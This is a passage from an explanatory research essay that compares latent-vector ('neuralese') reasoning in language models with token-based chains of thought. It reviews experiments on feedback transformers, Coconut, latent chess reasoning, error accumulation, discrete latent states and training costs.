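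The advantage shrinks when the models are compared at equal training computation. The last model used as much computation as ordinary training on 600 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues have no standard model trained on that many tokens, but the same interpolation suggests one would average about 51.0, compared with 51.9 for the feedback model. The advantage is about 2.7 points for the 200-billion-token model. The interpolation is rough, partly because the trillion-token model trained with larger batches than the others. Feedback looks most valuable where good training text is scarcer than computing power.

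Switching the feedback on and off in the same model isolates the wider channel more directly, because the weights, the number of layers per token and the passes over the question stay the same. Turning feedback on improved 11 of the 12 scores in the table, by about 1 to 2 points on average. With feedback off, the model trained on 200 billion tokens kept roughly half of its gain over the standard model, so that half came from the extra training passes. The models trained on 400 billion tokens lost nearly all of their gain when feedback was off.

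This is the best evidence here that a wider channel helps a model reason. But the gain is modest for a channel that is nominally over a thousand times wider, and it varied by task. Before instruction tuning, feeding vectors back did not consistently help on MATH-500, and after tuning it made little difference to instruction following or creative writing.

A second pass over the question added another 1.4 points to the last model's average, but it also deepens the computation before the answer begins. Further passes did not improve results on these four tests. They continued to improve validation loss and multiple-choice results, but most of the benefit came from the first extra pass.

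### Is the written reasoning shorter?

A model that can carry intermediate results in its vectors should need to write down fewer of them. Wang and colleagues found some support for this in models that had not yet been tuned and were given no worked examples in the prompt. They asked one model for the last nonzero digit in the decimal expansion of 137/500. With feedback off, it used more than 326 tokens on a long division, but with feedback on, it immediately wrote 0.274 and gave the answer.

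The difference is much smaller in the benchmark results for untuned models. Feedback shortened the average GSM8K solution from 242 tokens to 235 and the average MATH-500 solution from 620 to 607, but it lengthened the average HumanEval solution from 132 to 138. The effect also weakened after instruction tuning and when the prompt contained worked examples. Wang and colleagues think that examples written by ordinary models teach the feedback model to spell out every step. They suggest that training it on its own answers might preserve the shorter style, but they have not tested this.

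Even a large reduction wouldn't prove that the missing steps had moved into the vector, because the model might have done the division within a single forward pass or learned to skip unnecessary steps.

### Do models use what their thoughts contain?

A model may score better without using the content of its vectors. To test whether it uses that content, researchers can replace the vectors with ones that contain no information about the problem. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) did this with Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to play chess.

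The model first learned to explain each position in five written sections before giving a move. Kshirsagar then used Coconut's method to replace the first two sections with four continuous thoughts, and left the other three in words. Replacing a third section cut the share of legal moves from 48% to 19%, so Kshirsagar continued with the four-thought version. Reinforcement learning then rewarded good legal moves and gave any illegal move the lowest score.

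Training raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61% in a chess model that fed vectors back. The same kind of training brought a version that reasoned entirely in text to 52%, although the two runs differed in length and other settings. Neither version learned to play well, and each matched a chess engine's first choice about 10% of the time, roughly what random legal moves would achieve.

The next table shows the share of legal moves on 100 positions when Kshirsagar changed what the four thoughts contained. With the thoughts unaltered, the score after reinforcement learning is 58% here instead of 61% because repeated runs of the same model vary slightly.

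| Content of the four positions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 48% | 60% |
| None (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

An average vector, which contains nothing about the current board, worked as well as the real thoughts, and so did random vectors. Zeros made the model fail almost completely, probably because it had never received such an input. When Kshirsagar repeated the tests on the final model with 1,000 positions, removing the thoughts caused a small but statistically significant loss, but average and random vectors still made no detectable difference.

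Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning improved the model's weights and that the model does not use its thoughts as a scratchpad. The evidence is strong for this model and matches Coconut's result on ProsQA, where pause tokens could replace the thoughts.

However, the model didn't need its thoughts much, because it could still read the whole board and reason in the three remaining written sections. Reinforcement learning also didn't reward useful thoughts directly, since it can only adjust choices that involve chance, and the thoughts involve none. According to Kshirsagar, two other groups found that reinforcement learning failed to improve models that reason in vectors. One group attributed this to the same lack of randomness, which Butt and colleagues avoid by adding noise. Kshirsagar also tried drawing the thoughts at random from the model's 20 most likely tokens, but the share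 of legal moves reached only 50%.

A similar test on the full-bandwidth transformer could replace each fed-back vector with the average of all the vectors that had led to the same token. This would preserve the token's identity and the vector's usual size but remove everything else about the context. If scores then fell to the level without feedback, the model must have been using that contextual information.

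### Why trained vectors may stay underused

*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, the source of the bound on what written tokens can reveal, also studies how a model learns what to store in its latent vectors. In it, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on an enlarged version of GSM8K with several kinds of supervision.

| Training signal | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 43.1% |
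| Answer only, without thoughts | 18.7% |
| Answer only, with thoughts | 18.3% |
| Written steps replaced in stages | 31.2% |
| Stages, with each thought close to the average embedding of its step | 23.2% |
| Stages, with a decoder that rebuilds each step from one thought | 34.9% |
| Stages, with a decoder that rebuilds each step from two thoughts | 39.1% |

Latent thoughts did not help when training scored only the answer. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly an error in the answer affected each of six thoughts during training. Most of the correction went to the first thought and very little reached the later ones, so training gave no clear signal about what the later thoughts should contain.

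Replacing written steps with thoughts in stages helps because each new thought comes just before text that the model must predict. Training with the decoder also requires that the deleted step be recoverable from the thought that replaced it. Forcing each thought towards the average of the step's embeddings hurt performance. That average loses some of the step's content, and a thought can be useful without lying near it.

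They also trained a separate decoder to recover the written steps from each finished model's thoughts. The models with the most recoverable thoughts were the most accurate, and recovery became harder from the first thought to the sixth. This supports the view that many vectors carry far less information than they could. But the decoder was trained to recover only the written steps, so it would miss any useful information that the text never contained.

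Two of their results bear on bandwidth. Adding a second vector per step raised accuracy by about 4 points, although a step in these solutions is often as short as "12/4=3" and should fit easily into one vector. The second vector also adds a forward pass, and that extra computation may be what helped. In another experiment, they replaced every written token with its own vector. Accuracy approached that of written reasoning but did not exceed it, even though each vector could pass on far more than a token. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that vectors trained to reproduce a text are limited by what the text contains.

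These scores also depend heavily on training details. Resetting the optimiser (the part of the training program that keeps a record of recent changes) at each stage raised the staged method's score from 24.7% to 31.2%. Poor results from vectors may therefore reflect an immature training method.

### What a clean test needs

To isolate the effect of bandwidth, researchers could train several models that differ only in how much of the hidden state they feed back. The models would have the same layers and training text, make the same number of passes in training and over each question, and write answers of the same length. Researchers could control the bandwidth by replacing each fed-back state with the nearest entry in a fixed list of 2ᵇ vectors, which would limit it to at most b bits per step.

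With b = 17, the feedback could carry about as much information as a second token. If scores kept rising well beyond b = 17, the extra bits would be the reason. If 17 bits already gave most of the benefit, a model might do just as well by writing two tokens at each step. The comparison should also include a model trained the same way but fed a constant vector, which carries no bits.

Wang and colleagues did not vary the width in this way, but they did test how much of the hidden state gets through the learned matrix applied to it. They found that 1,530 of 1,536 independent directions get through. A random matrix would also let nearly all of them through, so this result cannot show how many of them later layers use.

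Wang and colleagues' models also have only 1 billion parameters. The researchers expect larger models to gain more, because a state that has passed through more layers should contain the results of more computation. Coconut's gains shrank as the models grew, but Hao and colleagues introduced vectors only after those models had finished training on text. Wang and colleagues' models learned to use feedback during the last quarter of their training on text, so Coconut's results may not predict well how latent feedback performs in larger models.

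## When is a narrow channel of discrete tokens the better one?

A channel that carries more of a model's results also carries more of its mistakes. Critics of neuralese argue that these mistakes add up over a long chain of reasoning, and that choosing a token prevents this the way a digital telephone relay does. An analogue relay amplifies noise along with the signal. A digital relay classifies each incoming pulse as a 0 or a 1 and sends out a new pulse, so a 1-volt pulse that arrives at 0.93 volts leaves at 1 volt.

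Suppose the correct scores for the next token are 4.1 for "add" and 3.2 for "subtract", and a small error in the hidden state changes them to 4.0 and 3.3. At temperature zero the program still picks "add", so the next pass starts from the same embedding as it would have without the error. If the model feeds its hidden state back instead, the error carries into the next pass.

Zou and colleagues, who proposed the Symbolic Index, call this a "discretization-reset" and prove that errors too small to change any token never change the last written step. The result follows almost directly from the definition, and it assumes that the program always takes the highest-scoring token. If the program samples instead, a small shift in the probabilities will occasionally change which token it picks.

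An ordinary model's attention cache preserves small errors, but they can't return to lower layers. An error stored at layer 5 affects only the layers above it, so it passes through a few dozen layers at most before the model reduces its output to a token. When a model feeds its latent vector back in as input, the same error can pass through the whole stack again at every step.

Critics add that mistakes in text are easier to repair. A wrong token is a discrete choice at a known position, so the model can reread it, try alternatives and continue from there. When a vector of 4,096 numbers is slightly off, nothing shows which part is wrong.

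### How fast errors grow

Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a factor a and adds a new error e. After n steps, the total is

error = e · (aⁿ − 1) / (a − 1),

or simply n · e if a = 1. The table uses e = 0.001 and 500 steps, for a signal of about size 1.

| Factor per step | Total if all new errors point the same way | Typical total if they point in random directions |
|---|---|---|
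| 1.01 | 14.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.007 |

Stretching the error by 1% at each step is enough to make it larger than the signal, while shrinking it by 1% keeps the total error below 0.1 however long the chain gets.

Tokens fail differently from latent vectors. If the model picks a wrong token with probability 0.0001 at each step, the chance of at least one error in 500 steps is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%, and the other 95% of runs contain no errors. If the model also corrected nine out of ten wrong tokens, only about 0.5% of runs would fail.

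Zou and colleagues derive a similar formula for a chain of M vectors of length d, with random noise of variance σ² added to each number at every step:

average squared error = d · σ² · (1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²).

Here L is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. They present this as exact, but it is generally an upper limit because L is the largest possible stretch. They also stress that errors accumulate even when L is below 1, which is true, but the sum then levels off. With L = 0.99, the typical error never exceeds about seven times that of a single step.

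They use this result to explain why Coconut did worse than written reasoning on GSM8K. But Coconut used only six continuous thoughts. If each step adds an error of 0.001, the total after six steps is 0.006 when each step multiplies the existing error by 1.01, and only 0.063 when each step doubles it. Accumulation could explain the gap only if each step added a large error or amplified existing errors enormously. Coconut's difficult training is at least as plausible a cause.

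Evidence from long chains is scarce. According to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), existing methods typically use only about 10 latent tokens, but the objection would matter most in chains of hundreds of steps.

*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) tests sensitivity to errors by adding random noise to the hidden states of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as it works on GSM8K. Coconut's accuracy fell clearly more than that of VITAL, a method that writes out some tokens between its latent steps. The noise was artificial, so the test doesn't measure how large a model's own errors are. The tokens that VITAL writes out include a much larger share of numbers than a full chain of thought does, and fewer function words and punctuation marks. Small errors do the most damage in numbers, since an answer of 41 is wrong if the correct answer is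 42.

### Remembering without keeping the errors

A model could keep errors from growing by shrinking them at each step, but a step that shrinks every difference between vectors also shrinks the differences that store information. Suppose a vector records "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 along some direction. If each step multiplies differences by 0.99, the two values are only 0.0066 apart after 500 steps, while the accumulated error can be almost 0.1. In the worst case, the model can no longer tell "yes" from "no" after about 180 steps.

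To keep a memory indefinitely, the network needs several stable states with gaps between them. Each step must pull a value towards the nearest stable state and away from the boundary between them. A simple rule that does this is

next x = tanh(2x),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Its stable states are about 0.96 and −0.96. A value of 0.3 moves to 0.54, 0.79 and 0.92 on its way to 0.96, and −0.3 moves to −0.96 in the same way. Close to either state, each step cuts an error to about a sixth of its size, so new errors of 0.001 never add up to more than about 0.0012.

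This number can now store one bit for as long as the errors stay small, but it can't store 0.3. Like a token, it rounds its content, which protects it from small errors but reduces its capacity. A vector of 4,096 numbers with two stable states each holds 4,096 bits, which is a quarter of what it could hold with 16 distinguishable values per number but still about 250 times a token's maximum. A trained network would probably store much less, because it would have to learn to keep all those states apart while also calculating with them.

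The noise objection therefore supports discrete states, but not a limit of 17 bits per step. It also applies only to information that has to last, so a result the model needs only on the next step can stay in continuous form.

### Discrete states in a wider channel

In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested discrete states inside a looped transformer. Each problem gives the values of some variables and defines the others as sums, differences or products, taking the remainder after division by 23. For example, if x₇ is 20 and x₄₂ is 2, their sum x₂₃ is 22. The researchers trained the models on problems with up to 32 variables and tested them on problems with up to 128, counting an answer as correct only if every variable was right.

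Altabaa and colleagues found that a looped model with continuous states did worse as problems grew larger than those it was trained on. When they converted its states to discrete symbols and also trained it to correct errors, it solved even the largest problems almost perfectly. Models that wrote out their reasoning in tokens also deteriorated quickly on larger problems, so discrete steps alone don't guarantee reliability.

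The successful model's channel was discrete but not narrow, because it kept a separate state at every position. For 128 variables with 23 possible values each, those states carry about 580 bits from one loop to the next, as much as 35 tokens. The model was also trained on the intermediate steps of a correct procedure, which aren't available for most real problems. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to discrete states keeping information in the same form at every depth, which is a different advantage from removing noise.

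A language model can also learn its own discrete symbols. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) converts continuous states into "discrete latent tokens", which a model can learn to produce by ordinary next-token prediction. The paper reports higher accuracy than three continuous methods, including CODI, on five sets of mathematics problems. The method keeps the stability of tokens but gives up much of their transparency, because people need a separate decoder to read the symbols.

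### A feedback loop that stays stable

The full-bandwidth transformer is direct evidence against the noise objection, because training made its unstable feedback loop stable. Wang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens with two mixtures of single and repeated passes over the text. They then ran the feedback for many more passes than they had used in training.

| Training batches with one pass | With two | With three | Result beyond the trained number of passes |
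|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | none | prediction error and hidden states become unstable |
| 75% | 22% | 3% | prediction error stays flat for 30 passes, and the loop is still stable at 1,000 |

With the second mixture, the change in the hidden states from pass to pass shrank, then levelled off at a small value. The model also wrote answers of several hundred tokens without breaking down.

But the recipe is fragile. When Wang and colleagues used the second mixture for a model trained on 400 billion tokens, the loop again became unstable beyond the trained number of passes. It stabilised when they either increased the three-pass batches to four passes or used three passes throughout the last quarter of training. They chose these schedules by trial and error and can't explain why three passes are usually enough.

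To guard against growing errors, they also kept the top-layer state at a constant size, normalised the combined input, and used the same matrix to read embeddings in and score tokens at the output. During training, they also added a little random noise to each fed-back vector so that the model would learn to tolerate small deviations. Removing the noise made predictions slightly worse but did not make the loop unstable. They did not test whether the constant size or the shared matrix was necessary.

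This result shows that feedback doesn't have to amplify errors over long texts, but it doesn't test a chain made only of vectors. The model still receives a sampled token at every step and can read its attention cache. Both give it fresh, reliable information about the text, which can correct errors that build up in the vector.

The rapid settling may also mean that the loop has a short memory, as one would expect of a loop that shrinks errors. After three passes, a state has influenced inputs at most two positions ahead, and further passes change little. On ordinary text, then, the model seems to get little from a long chain of vectors that it couldn't recover from the tokens and the cache. This might not hold for tasks that force the model to keep more in its vectors.

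### Vectors without tokens

While designing a system that proves mathematical statements, Zhou and Li (2026, *SCOPE*) gave a 135-million-parameter model a rule, such as a fixed way of reordering a list. The model had to apply the rule repeatedly, keeping the current state in its own vectors instead of writing it out as tokens, and then report the final state. Each application of the rule is one hop.

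| How the model carries the state | Final states reported correctly |
|---|---|
| Hidden state fed back as a continuous vector | 1% to 6% beyond two hops |
| Continuous registers | 2.5% on average |
| Values rounded to a fixed list | 10% to 15% |
| Rounded values, with keys in token format and gradually longer chains in training | 100% at every length from 1 to 16 hops |

The keys are the labels the model uses to look up the stored values. Neither the token-format keys nor the gradual training was enough alone. With the keys but without gradual training, the model needed three to four times as much training.

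Zhou and Li conclude that a state must be tied to discrete symbols to survive from step to step. Their result fits the objection that noise builds up over steps, but the model fails by the third hop, which seems too sudden for a slow build-up of small errors. Reordering two lists in the same way doesn't change the distance between them, so a model that had learned the rule would neither amplify nor shrink its errors. More likely, the model hadn't learned the rule properly. Rounding the values, which should have removed small errors, brought accuracy only to 15%.

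It is also unclear whether the version with pure vector feedback received the gradual training that the successful version needed. The comparison covers one very small model and two random starting points. It is good evidence that pure vector chains are hard to train, but weak evidence that they can't work. It doesn't conflict with the stability of the full-bandwidth transformer, which always had tokens available.

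The same research shows how badly a chain of tokens can fail. When the small model wrote out whole proofs, it got each number right about 79% of the time, and a proof contained about 15 numbers on average. If the errors are independent and every number matters, the chance of a correct proof is

0.79¹⁵ ≈ 3%.

The model proved one of the 20 such problems sampled and none in a harder set of 218. Choosing a token removes small errors, but it doesn't correct a wrong number, and every later step builds on that number.

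Zhou and Li solved this in their final system by limiting the model to choosing the next operation. A conventional program does the exact arithmetic and returns the current state at each step, so the model no longer has to carry the state forward in either tokens or vectors. This system proved 191 of the 218 statements.

### Training one step after another

Feeding vectors back also makes training less parallel, which the multi-pass method only partly avoids. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that this matters most in pretraining, when a model processes enormous amounts of existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model must generate its answers one step at a time anyway. AI companies once used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for later training, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 implied that it had used about equal amounts for the two.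 If that split becomes common, the loss of parallel training will matter less.

However, reinforcement learning can also have this problem. Companies often train a model on answers that a slightly older version wrote, which requires the probability that the current version gives each token. An ordinary transformer calculates these probabilities in one parallel pass, but with latent feedback, an exact calculation for a 10,000-token answer takes 10,000 sequential passes.

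Wang and colleagues suggest two shortcuts for training. The first reuses the older model's hidden states, which introduces a bias because the current model would have produced different ones. The second approximates the current model's states with a few parallel passes. In their measurements, the approximation error fell sharply with the second pass and levelled off after the third. They have not yet trained a model with either shortcut.

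Latent feedback also rules out the usual form of multi-token prediction, which speeds up generation by producing several tokens per step. A feedback model can't start on a token until it has the previous token's hidden state.

More computation per example can slow training even when there are enough processors. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* notes that companies rarely let a training run exceed six months. If each batch of text takes longer to process, fewer batches fit into that time, and larger batches make up for this only up to a point.

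Other architectures may avoid some of these drawbacks. *JEPA-Reasoner* (2025) uses one component to reason in vectors and another to turn the result into text. It reports that this design trains efficiently in parallel with no loss of reasoning performance compared with Coconut, and that it resists noise better when generating structured sequences.

### Sampling and search

Sampling tokens lets a model try a problem in different ways. If it has a 20% chance of solving a problem per attempt, ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once. A model that reasons in continuous thoughts without randomness loses this benefit.

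Tokens also make it easier to search through alternatives. The model assigns a probability to every possible token at each step, so a program can return to the 40th token of a solution, replace it with the next most likely one and continue from there. A continuous thought comes with no ranked list of alternatives. The program could shift the vector in thousands of directions, but most of these shifts would either make no difference or spoil the thought.

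Adding noise to the vectors, as Butt and colleagues did, restores variety between attempts but doesn't supply meaningful branches. Latent feedback avoids the problem because the program still samples every token. Wang and colleagues allowed three attempts per problem in their programming tests, and they take the higher scores as a sign that feedback doesn't reduce the variety of the answers. A search program would only have to save one more vector at each branching point, which is about 3 kilobytes for their 1,536-number vectors.

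### A written record to learn from

People have written down a great deal of reasoning, and models learn from it how to set out a proof or plan a program. No comparable collection of reasoning in vectors exists. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* calls natural language a possible "strong local optimum" for this reason. If a company's model already reasons well in text, retraining it might cost more than shorter reasoning would save. The model also has to write essays, emails and code in human language, so if it thought in very different concepts, it would have to translate them.

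*MUX* makes vectors from existing text by dividing each written solution into short spans and training each latent token to match one of them. But this method still needs the written solutions, and its training does little to encourage the vectors to hold any other information, so it can only be a first step towards using their extra capacity.

Zou and colleagues argue that models like Coconut can't avoid such a start. They prove, in a simplified setting, that training directly on vectors fails because the states the model produces at first don't resemble those of valid reasoning. Gradually replacing written steps with vectors closes this gap, so the vectors depend on written examples.

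Latent feedback trains on ordinary text, so it needs no collection of vectors or worked solutions. This reply to the data objection has the most experimental support, but it applies only to models that keep writing tokens.

### Does a bottleneck help a model specialise?

Narrow channels can be useful in themselves. An autoencoder's deliberately small middle layer, for instance, forces the network to find a compact description of its input. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* raises the possibility that tokens do something similar for language models. The lowest layers receive a clean embedding instead of everything accumulated at the previous position, so they can specialise in grammar and other basic features of the text.

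This is plausible, but the full-bandwidth transformer provides some evidence against a large effect. With feedback switched off, it predicted text only slightly worse than a standard transformer, so its lower layers could still handle plain tokens. Its gates also let through different parts of the vector depending on the token, so the model can learn its own filter instead of using the fixed one that a vocabulary would impose.

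A fixed filter might still help when training data are limited, since the model has less to learn. It may also keep irrelevant details of one step from influencing the next.

### Passing more text instead

If one token is too little, the model could pass on several. One proposal is

next input = encode(decode(hidden state)),

where a small decoder turns the hidden state into a short piece of text and an encoder turns that text into the next input. The text could be a few words, a sentence or perhaps a paragraph.

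Eight tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 133 bits. That is far below the thousands of bits that Kuratov and colleagues stored in one vector, but it may be enough if most steps have only a few results to pass on. The model would keep the benefits of rounding and sampling, and people could still read what passes from one step to the next.

The benefit of writing several tokens per pass depends on whether the model then makes fewer passes or writes more tokens. If a 32-layer model writes the same 1,000 tokens in groups of eight, it makes only 125 passes, and its longest chain of computation falls from 32,000 layers to 4,000, not counting the small decoder. Each pass carries more information, but the model does much less computation in total. If it still makes 1,000 passes, it keeps its depth but produces 8,000 tokens, which someone has to store and monitor.

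The decoder's output isn't guaranteed to be readable either. A decoder that writes its eight tokens in order and learns from normal text should produce normal sentences. If it chose all eight independently, the groups would have no counterpart in human writing, and training could turn them into a code that people can't read. The best length for each piece of text is also unknown. Attention works by comparing many separate vectors, so compressing a whole paragraph into one input may lose more than it gains.
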